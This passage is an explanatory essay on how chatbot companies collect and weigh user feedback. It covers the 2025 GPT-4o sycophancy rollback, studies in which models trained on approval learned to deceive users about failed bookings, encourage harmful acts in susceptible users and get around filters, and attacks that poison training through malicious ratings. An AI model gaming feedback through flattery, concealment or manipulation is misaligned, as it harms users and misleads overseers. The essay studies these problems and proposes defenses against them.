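### People whom no channel reaches

Weighting feedback cannot represent people who have no chance of giving it. The largest such group is often people who have stopped using the product. Suppose a chatbot gains 1,000 users and 600 are satisfied. Within a month, 60 of the satisfied users and 300 of the dissatisfied ones leave. If everyone who remained answered an in-app survey, 84% would report being satisfied, up from 60%, although nobody had changed their mind.

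The company can email former users who agreed to be emailed when they signed up, or survey people it recruits outside the product. Outside recruitment also reaches people who tried the chatbot once without an account and people who avoid it because it works badly in their language.

Chatbots also affect people who don't use them. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude labeled someone in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship. The user may press thumbs up, but the person Claude described can't give feedback and may never learn that the conversation took place. That person might have given a very different account of the same events.

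Surveying people whom users discuss with a chatbot would usually mean revealing a private conversation, so a company can't simply add them to its sample. It could recruit couples or colleagues who both consent, have one of them ask the chatbot for advice about a disagreement, and ask the other whether the answer was fair. It could also have annotators judge how answers treat people who aren't present. Annotators would know only the user's side, but they could check whether the chatbot had acknowledged that it also knew only that side.

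## How models and users game feedback

A model can learn to win approval that its answers don't deserve, and users can give misleading feedback to change how the model answers other people. These problems need different defenses because users who approve of a flattering answer are giving sincere feedback.

### The GPT-4o update that users preferred

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward based on thumbs ratings, fresher data and adjustments to memory. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

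A made-up example shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the primary reward and 0.5 on predicted thumbs up, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If thumbs have weight w and the primary reward has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer wins when

0.4w > 0.3(1 − w), or w > 0.43.

If two changes each shifted a quarter of the weight toward users' approval, neither alone would affect this choice, but together they would reverse it.

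OpenAI's automated tests of a ChatGPT update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that users preferred the update's responses to those of other candidate versions and were more likely to come back daily. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and chose to trust the user data.

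The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. On Sunday OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. The rollback only partly fixed the problem, since CEO Sam Altman described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and OpenAI had returned to one of them. The company later committed to blocking launches over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good.

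GPT-4o had also learned from pairwise choices. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, describe training on comparisons that ChatGPT showed users millions of times a day. They report that early versions trained heavily on such signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where visitors make the same kind of choice.

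### What OpenAI has said since

OpenAI's first statement on the rollback of its flattering GPT‑4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed a focus on short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In August 2025, *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* reported that OpenAI had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. The company also tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, although the flattering update had also done well on daily returns.

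Commercial pressure soon pushed the other way. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by year's end. In December, Altman asked for "better use of user signals" and wanted OpenAI at the top of LM Arena. The company told Schechner and colleagues that it had adjusted training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balanced it with expert review.

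In October 2026, the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus reported in *Egy korszak véget ér* that OpenAI was putting more emphasis on ChatGPT disagreeing with users when it has good reason to. None of these statements gives the weight of any signal or explains how OpenAI measures long-term satisfaction, so outsiders can't tell whether users' later judgments affect training.

### Training on simulated users

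*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested how extreme a model's behavior might become when it is trained for user approval. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, a small model with safety training, and used other language models to simulate its users. In each round, the model talked with the simulated users. The researchers then labeled the best-received conversations thumbs up and the worst thumbs down, and used KTO to update the model's weights. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

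| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the user and leave out the risks |
| Booking a trip | No mention that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice about a first harmful step, such as smoking | Advice that led them to take the step, which the simulation made pleasant | To play down the dangers |
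| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In the therapy setting, the team then made only some users susceptible, with background information suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The other users seemed independent. Even when 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

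Average ratings would hide this, because if all of the susceptible 2% switched from thumbs down to thumbs up, overall approval would rise by two percentage points, which looks like an ordinary improvement. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing no susceptible users. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity also showed no difference from the original model.

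The team tried two remedies. Mixing in standard safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce harmful behavior but made the model look better on the public tests. Filtering, in which GPT-4o-mini removed conversations it considered harmful before each update, worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about bookings. But the simulated users still disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to avoid mentioning it by discouraging the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

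Reading the model's reasoning may not expose the problem either. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, the model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

### How realistic were these users?

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated ratings don't represent real users in every setting, and that the advice setting is unrealistic because the harmful step leads to a good experience. They argue that only a small minority needs to react this way. The booking setting doesn't need a vulnerable minority, because no user can see that the tool has failed.

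But the simulation made gaming easier than it would be in a real product. Companies usually combine users' ratings with other rewards, and few users leave a rating. If 2% of users are susceptible and users rate 0.6% of answers, a million answers produce about 120 ratings from susceptible users and 5,880 from everyone else. The model would also need clues about who is susceptible, although a chatbot with memory may have plenty. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 Claude conversations, but these users won't necessarily rate bad advice highly.

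The GPT-4o update later showed that a real product can become more flattering when user feedback has more influence in training, though it didn't show that the model treated susceptible users differently.

Annotators should be harder to target than users, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer. But different annotators can still make the same mistakes. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback produced models that misled annotators about factual and coding questions.

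### Rating the advice that discourages an apology

Real people also reward validation that may harm them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When a Reddit community had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

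The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 US participants. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, they described a real conflict from their own lives and exchanged eight rounds of messages with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot. The table gives the effect of sycophancy in points on seven-point scales:

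| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, AI or human label varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
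| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In their letters to the other person, 75% of participants who received critical replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received sycophantic ones. Making the replies warmer or more machine-like had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, so making a chatbot sound less friendly probably wouldn't help.

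These experiments compare approval with disapproval, without a neutral condition. The researchers found that people often read neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel vindicated. The imagined conflicts are easier to interpret because the forum had given a verdict on them. The experiments also measured intentions after a single conversation, not whether anyone made up with a friend. Even so, because participants were randomly assigned, the experiments show that the same replies raised ratings and lowered people's willingness to repair a relationship. A company that trained on any of the last four measures in the table would reward the sycophantic reply.

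### Users who rate to steer the model

Users with good intentions can still give strategic feedback. Suppose nine people rate an answer 70 out of 100 on average, and a tenth person thinks it deserves 60. An honest rating gives an average of 69, but a rating of 1 pulls it down to 63. A reward model trained on ratings learns something close to an average, so it gives users the same incentive to exaggerate. Using the median would remove that incentive here, because any rating below the median has the same effect on it. But no method removes the incentive in every situation. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that a voting rule sometimes rewards a false vote if it can pick any of three or more options, doesn't use chance, and doesn't give one voter all the power.

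In brigading, a group coordinates its ratings, for example to punish a chatbot's answers on a political subject. Vote rigging on a comparison site means voting to move a particular model up or down the ranking, regardless of which answer is better. Developers and their investors care about these rankings, so some people have a financial motive to rig them. If a developer also trains on the site's votes, rigging can affect the model as well as its reputation.

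Users who poison feedback try to change what a model tells other users. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed in simulated training that one person with ordinary access could do this using only prompts and ratings. Malicious ratings led a 7-billion-parameter model to state false facts, repeat fake financial news and write insecure code, while its scores on a general test hardly changed. The attack worked with two training methods, KTO and DPO.

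The team didn't attack a live product, and in one of the main experiments 10% of the 2,000 examples were malicious. The honest ratings a large company collects would far outnumber one attacker's. Hillel and colleagues warn against relying on that, citing evidence that the number of malicious examples can matter more than their share.

Companies have three main defenses:

- **Caps** limit how much one account can contribute. Suppose an answer has 1,000 honest ratings, 70% of them positive, and ten accounts each add 30 thumbs down. The positive share falls to 54%. With a cap of three ratings per account, it falls only to 68%. A cap does nothing against 300 people who each rate once.
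- **Trust scores** give more weight to accounts whose earlier ratings agreed with fact-checkers or expert reviewers. Scores based on agreement with other users are riskier, because they would discount the one person who noticed a dangerous dose. New users also have no record, so heavy reliance on trust scores would make feedback less representative.
- **Review** means that people examine sudden bursts of similar ratings before training. They should also compare the old and new models' answers on subjects that attract false claims, since general tests can miss a planted one.

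Companies can also make manipulation harder by inviting feedback at random. If a company asks for feedback on one conversation in 1,000 and ignores volunteered ratings when it trains, a malicious user needs about 1,000 conversations to get one chance to influence the model. This makes an attack slow and easier to notice, but the company also discards most of the honest feedback.

### How a model could game each channel

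The next table returns to gaming by the model and asks how it could raise each score without helping the user:

| Channel | A way to raise the score without helping | What makes this harder |
|---|---|---|
| Binary rating | Flatter the user, or hide a failure | Users notice some failures at once, such as code that doesn't run |
| Pairwise choice | Sound more confident or agreeable than the other answer | The other answer may reveal what is missing |
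| Written critique or correction | Conceal mistakes so that nobody complains, or give in to mistaken complaints | A specific complaint may contain a claim that someone can check |
| Continuing the conversation | Give half an answer, or start an argument | Very little in the short term |
| Returning to the product | Make the user dependent | Dissatisfied users can leave |
| Accepting or keeping a change | Suggest only easy changes, or write code with hidden faults | Running and testing the code |
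| Follow-up survey | Create false beliefs or attachments that last | Time for the user to discover mistakes |
| Hindsight rating | Keep better alternatives out of sight | The rater learns at least part of the outcome |

Meta's chatbots learned shortcuts like these during training, such as the increasingly frequent farewells that Han and colleagues observed and the emojis in version 12.

The same feedback channel can be much harder to game on one task than on another. It is hard for a model to earn a thumbs up for a broken spreadsheet formula, because the user can see the result. When a user asks who was to blame for an argument, they have only their own side of the story and the chatbot's reply, so they have little to check the reply against. Continued conversation seems to be the easiest signal to game in general, since an incomplete answer can keep the user talking without making them believe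 anything false.

### Is richer feedback harder to game?

The argument for richer feedback is that a model would have to satisfy the user in several ways at once, and that a detailed complaint is harder to fake than a click. This is partly true. If users write that an answer gave the wrong notice period, more flattery won't fix the error, and a developer can look up the correct one.

But extra questions help only if they bring in information that the model's answer didn't shape. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophancy raised people's ratings of the adviser on all four measures. Participants often described the sycophantic models as objective, fair or honest, so asking them to explain their ratings could have made the case for sycophancy look stronger. By contrast, in the shopping experiment described earlier, a single rating was enough to expose a deceptive chatbot once buyers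 learned what they had bought.

Suppose a misleading answer has a 20% chance of getting a favorable reply to each of three feedback questions. If the replies are independent, all three will be favorable only 0.8% of the time. If they all depend only on whether the user believes the answer, all three will be favorable 20% of the time, and the two extra questions will add no information.

Richer feedback can also give malicious users more influence. A false correction can specify exactly what the model should say, whereas a thumbs down can only discourage an answer the model has already given. Developers who train on written corrections therefore need stricter review than those who only count ratings.

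A follow-up survey helps only if users discover the truth, and most of those whom Sharma and colleagues saw act on false beliefs apparently didn't. Suppose some users suspect, wrongly, that their colleagues are plotting against them. If the chatbot explains that the evidence is weak, 60% endorse its answer three months later. If it confirms the plot, 90% of those who still believe in it endorse the answer, compared with 10% of those who have found out the truth. When a share d has found out, the endorsement rate for the false answer is

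0.9(1 − d) + 0.1d = 0.9 − 0.8d.

This is above 60% whenever fewer than 37.5% of users discover the truth. A model trained on the survey could score even higher by choosing claims that are hard to check, or by discouraging users from talking to people who might correct them. Unlike an immediate rating, which rewards false claims even if users later discover the truth, a late survey favors false claims that go undetected, so it doesn't replace fact-checking.

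Attachment is harder to judge because there may be no false claim to correct. Fortune (2026) reported that users were protesting OpenAI's plan to retire GPT-4o that February, partly because they found the newer model cold. OpenAI said 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Fortune estimated at about 100,000 people. A satisfaction survey of this group would probably have favored keeping the model, long after any novelty had worn off. Their loyalty may reflect a considered judgment or a dependence they would rather not have, and a satisfaction score wouldn't show which.

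## Combining several channels in one design

A company usually has plenty of weak feedback, such as clicks and return visits, and little strong feedback, such as answers from users who know how things turned out. If it collects both, it has to decide how much weight to give each signal and which to exclude from training.

### Weighing many signals against one trusted one

Social scientists have methods for measuring things they can't observe, such as quality of life or political ideology. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) applies these methods to Twitter. It treats an item's value to the user as a hidden variable V, which is 1 if the user values the item and 0 if not. Clicks, replies and reading time are noisy signs of V. The designer trusts one further behavior, the anchor A, enough to say in advance how often it goes with value. The data then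 determine how much the other behaviors should count.

Their anchor was Twitter's "See less often" button, on the assumption that nobody presses it for something they value. The method also makes three general assumptions:

- Whatever else the user has done, they press the anchor at different rates for items they value and items they don't.
- Pressing the anchor doesn't cause any of the other behaviors. This is plausible because it is usually the last thing a user does with an item.
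- A press is equally trustworthy whatever the user did beforehand.

For each combination b of other behaviors,

P(A = 1, b) = P(A = 1 | b, V = 1) P(b, V = 1) + P(A = 1 | b, V = 0) P(b, V = 0),

and a matching equation holds for A = 0. The company can count how often the combinations on the left occur. If it also knows the two press rates, it has two equations with two unknowns, and can work out how often users valued items with behavior b. On Twitter the press rate for valued items is zero by assumption, so the solution is short:

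share not valued, given b = press rate given b / press rate for unvalued items.

Suppose users press "See less often" on 1.4% of the notifications they click, and on 4% of the clicked ones they don't value. Then they didn't value 35% (1.4/4) of the notifications they clicked, and valued the other 65%.

The 4% is difficult to estimate because nobody can observe it. Milli and colleagues derived such rates by assuming that users valued half of the notifications Twitter's algorithm chose and none of the random ones. Clicks on random notifications then show how often people click on things they don't value. They call this a heuristic for rough estimates, and the assumption that every random notification is worthless is strong. The results are therefore better for ranking behaviors than for measuring how much users value anything.

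The model also has to describe correctly which behaviors lead to which. Users often open a tweet before deciding that they want fewer like it, so clicked notifications get more presses. A model that ignores this link might use the press rate for all unvalued notifications, say 2%, and conclude that 70% of clicked ones had no value. Using three days of Twitter data, the team compared estimates with and without the link, starting from an assumed 50% chance of value:

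| Behavior | Estimated chance of value, link ignored | Link included |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked the notification | 31.6% | 65.2% |
| Watched the video | 25.4% | 77.2% |
| Replied | 57.0% | 93.2% |
| Stayed on the tweet for over 12 seconds | 24.5% | 94.8% |

Without the link, most behaviors appeared to be evidence against value. Adding it also let the model learn from combinations of behaviors. A long session in the app was strong evidence of value if the user had opened the app from the notification (90.6%), but not if they were already in the app when they clicked the notification (64.1%).

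### What a bad anchor does

The Twitter experiment tested the effect of a wrong link but not of a wrong anchor. Milli and colleagues rejected likes as the anchor because people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation. Even the anchor they chose, "See less often", seems to miss some engagement without value. The paper gives angry replies as an example of such engagement, yet the model gave a reply a 93% chance of indicating value, possibly because people who reply in anger don't press "See less often".

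The thumbs up would be a bad anchor for a chatbot, though it is the obvious choice, because users may give one to an answer that flatters them but doesn't serve them well. Suppose users give a thumbs up to 1% of the answers that serve them well, and the company assumes they never give one to any other answer. If flattering answers get a thumbs up 0.9% of the time and frank ones 0.5%, the company would conclude that 90% of the flattering answers served users well, compared with 50% of the frank ones. Any behavior that tends to follow flattery, such as a long evening conversation, would then get a high weight too. More data would make these weights more precise but wouldn't correct them. Anthropic's study of Claude's ratings suggests that this danger is real.

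A thumbs down is no safer, because users also give it to accurate warnings and appropriate refusals. For a coding agent, a user undoing a change might be a reasonable negative anchor. For personal advice, the best candidate is a later survey answer from a randomly invited user. But a company with enough of these answers can train a surrogate model to predict them, which requires fewer assumptions about which behaviors cause which. The anchor method is therefore most useful to companies without such a survey, though they should still check its results against a small one.

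### Weighted sums and vetoes

The simpler and more common method is a fixed weighted sum, such as the one Meta used for hearts, helpfulness and safety. Everyone can see how much each signal counts, but good weights are hard to find. Cunningham and colleagues report that feeds typically rank posts by a sum of predicted actions, often with hundreds of further terms, and that platforms have no agreed method for finding the weights that maximize retention. Experiments can test only a few combinations of weights, and differences between users bias ordinary usage data.

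Weights also go out of date. When Twitter began playing videos automatically, watching one presumably became weaker evidence of interest. The right weights can depend on the subject as well. In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments or shares to move political posts up the feed.

How much people use a chatbot probably deserves little weight. In Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a survey of about 2,000 Claude users, well-being was more closely linked to how people approached AI than to how much they used Claude. The study was observational, so it doesn't show that deliberate use makes people happier, but it gives companies little reason to count extra minutes of use as a benefit.

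A weighted sum also lets a high score on one signal make up for a low score on another. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.60 for predicted approval and 0.95 for accuracy, while a flattering one scores 0.95 for predicted approval and 0.70 for accuracy. With equal weights, the flattering answer scores higher overall, at 0.825 to 0.775. A rule that rejects any answer scoring below 0.90 for accuracy would exclude the flattering one however much users liked it.

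But a veto ignores differences above its threshold. An answer with 0.91 for accuracy and 0.80 for approval would beat one with 0.99 and 0.75, although the second has the higher sum. A sensible compromise is to veto unacceptable answers and rank the rest by their sums. The veto still depends on a checker that the model can learn to get around. When Williams and colleagues filtered out lies about failed bookings, the model learned to talk users out of the trip.

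### Should the best signal stay out of training?

A company can also keep a signal out of training and use it only to judge finished models. Companies that run feeds already use different measures for different decisions. According to Cunningham and colleagues, they may rank individual posts by predicted clicks, use short tests to decide which changes to launch, and use long holdouts to check whether a team has met its goals.

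Training on a signal makes it weaker evidence, which is the reason to hold one back. In the shopping experiment, only the later ratings exposed the deceptive chatbot. If a training score keeps rising while a reserved score stays flat, the company knows something is wrong, though it doesn't yet know the cause.

The argument against reserving a channel is that it keeps the best evidence out of training. A company that trains on quick choices but not on its follow-up survey may find, release after release, that users later regret the advice, and have to guess how to fix it. Training on hindsight ratings made the shopping chatbot more honest.

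A reserved signal also loses some of its independence when the company uses it to choose between versions. Suppose ten versions are equally good and each gets 10,000 survey answers. If about half the answers are positive, each version's satisfaction rate has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, so the best-looking version will appear about 0.8 points better than average by luck alone. This distortion is small compared with what thousands of reinforcement learning updates can produce, but it adds up if the company chooses versions this way for years.

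The independent check has to be a different kind of evidence, such as fact-checking or expert review. Training on half of the respondents and testing on the other half would expose a reward model that had learned random noise, but it wouldn't expose a chatbot that creates lasting false beliefs, because respondents in both halves would hold them.

On balance, a company with only one good measure of users' later judgments should keep that measure out of training. Once it has a second measure with different weaknesses, it can train on some of the survey answers and still have a way to detect gaming.

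### Session surveys and interviews run by AI

Anthropic already keeps one kind of feedback out of training. Its coding agent, Claude Code, sometimes asks, "How is Claude doing this session?" Anthropic's *Data usage* explains that this prompt records only the user's rating or dismissal. Claude Code may then ask separately whether Anthropic can see the transcript. If the user agrees, Anthropic receives the transcript, including any source code in it, and keeps it for up to six months. Anthropic can't use the ratings or these transcripts to train its models.

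Feedback buttons that look alike can have very different consequences for the user. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* lists users' permission as one of the grounds for training on consumer chats. The company has different rules for thumbs. As of October 2025, a thumbs up or down led Anthropic to store the whole conversation for up to five years, and it could use that feedback in training.

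In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) introduced an interviewer powered by Claude. Researchers and the model write a plan together, and the model then asks questions for 10 to 15 minutes, adapting its follow-ups. Afterward, the researchers analyze the transcripts with its help. The first test involved 1,250 professionals. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes a larger round, in which 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries gave interviews in 70 languages within a week.

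Interviews can get closer than ratings to people's considered interests because they give people a reason to reflect. Many participants began by talking about productivity. When the interviewer asked what that would make possible, some who had wanted AI to handle their email said they really wanted more time with their families.

Still, these are self-reports from people who agreed to be interviewed by an AI about AI. In the first test, 65% of professionals described AI's main role as working with them and 35% as doing tasks for them. In a separate analysis of Claude conversations, the figures were 47% and 49%. The samples differed, so the gap doesn't prove that people misdescribed their habits, but a company shouldn't treat interview answers as a record of behavior.

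It isn't publicly known whether Anthropic has trained a model on the interviews. Anthropic told participants in the December 2025 sessions that it would use their responses to improve its models and services, and its later privacy policy for interviews lists model training as a permitted use. The interviews can also affect Claude indirectly, since Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page says the team turns its findings into new evaluations and changes to Claude's behavior.

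### A worked design

Consider a general chatbot with a million conversations a day. The company could use four feedback channels and a fact check:

| Source | How the company collects it | Role in training | Role in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs with optional reasons | A button on every answer | None as a reward; helps find examples to repair | Early warning of faults |
| Side-by-side choices | A random 1 in 500 conversations | Trains the reward model | Quick comparison of versions |
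| Text corrections | Found in ordinary messages | General ones change the default model | Test cases for old mistakes |
| Follow-up survey | Random users, three weeks later | None | Decides launches |
| Fact check | A random sample of answers | A separate automatic checker vetoes inaccurate answers | Decides launches |

After a thumbs down, the user can choose a reason such as "wrong facts", "ignored my request", "tone" or "too slow". Reports of slow answers go to the engineers who run the servers, and reports of wrong facts go to fact-checkers. The company counts thumbs up and thumbs down separately, per 1,000 conversations.

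The side-by-side prompt appears in 2,000 conversations a day. If 60% of users respond, the company gets about 100,000 responses in 12 weeks. Users can skip the prompt or say that both answers are bad, and the company corrects for answer length before training. It also leaves out conversations where someone seems distressed.

A language model sorts text corrections into general and personal ones. The company checks the general ones where it can before using them in training. With the user's permission, the product stores personal ones, such as "Keep it shorter", and applies them only for that user.

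The company draws users at random for the follow-up survey, then picks one conversation from each, so heavy users don't dominate the sample. It shows each user the original exchange and asks, "Knowing what you know now, would you want the same answer again?" The separate fact check covers mistakes that users never discover.

Suppose a new version wins 55% of side-by-side choices against the old one, but the share of users who later say they would want the same answer again falls from 50% to 47%. The company doesn't launch the new version. Staff compare the two versions' answers on the topics where that share fell most, and look for flattery or missing warnings.

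### How many answers the survey needs

To compare two versions with satisfaction rates near p, the number of answers needed for each is

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²,

where d is the smallest difference the company wants to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For p = 0.5, the formula gives:

| Difference to detect | Answers per version | Invitations per version at a 20% response rate |
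|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 39,200 | 196,000 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 49,000 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 7,850 |

Detecting a two-point change therefore takes about 10,000 answers for each version. At a 20% response rate, that requires 50,000 invitations per version, or 100,000 in all. That rate may be optimistic. In *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, Faisal (2026) reports that 624 of the 2,192 people Anthropic surveyed in March (28%) answered again in September, but all of them had already completed one survey. At a 10% response rate, the company would need 200,000 invitations.

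As with thumbs, a change in who replies can distort the comparison, however large the sample. If both versions satisfy half of their users, but the response rate among satisfied users rises from 20% to 22% with the new version while dissatisfied users still reply at 20%, the new version's measured satisfaction is 22/42, or 52.4%. That false gain of 2.4 points is larger than the difference the survey was designed to detect. The company should recontact a random sample of those who didn't reply before it trusts a gain of two points.

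### What the design costs users and the company

If each side-by-side prompt adds 300 words and users read every word, 2,000 prompts a day take up about 40 hours of users' time. The company should limit how often it asks any one person for feedback, for example to one request of any kind every three months, and measure whether the prompts drive people away.

Following up on sensitive conversations is harder. An email asking how a breakup went could reveal the subject to anyone who sees the screen. The invitation should be neutral and appear inside the product, with the topic hidden until the user opens it. The company should ask separately for permission to contact the user, to link the answer to the conversation, and to train on the answer or the conversation. Anthropic's session survey similarly separates the rating from the transcript. For its AI interviews, however, Anthropic may combine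 responses with aggregated summaries of how participants use Claude.

Consent can also bias the results. For Claude Code on consumer plans, Anthropic keeps data for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if they don't. Under rules like these, a survey sent after three months could show the original answer only to users who had allowed training, who may trust the company more than others do. Leaving out all sensitive topics would protect privacy but miss the advice that matters most. A paid panel of volunteers who agree to follow-ups beforehand could cover some of those topics, although volunteers also differ from other users.

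Covering several languages requires a larger survey, because an overall average can hide a failure in a language that few people use. If 2% of users write in a certain language, a survey of 10,000 people includes about 200 of them, which is only enough to detect a difference of about 14 points. Detecting a five-point difference would take nearly 8,000 invitations per version in that language alone. Translators should test the questions with native speakers, and the company should compare versions within each language, since people in different places may use the same scale differently.

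The survey also slows down releases because it takes six weeks, with two to collect conversations, three to wait and one to receive replies. Cursor can update its coding model several times a day. The chatbot company could give the new version to 10% of users during those six weeks and use a surrogate prediction to decide whether to expand the test early. For career advice, where the useful answer may take three months to arrive, it would have to keep the old version running for a random group of users long after the launch.
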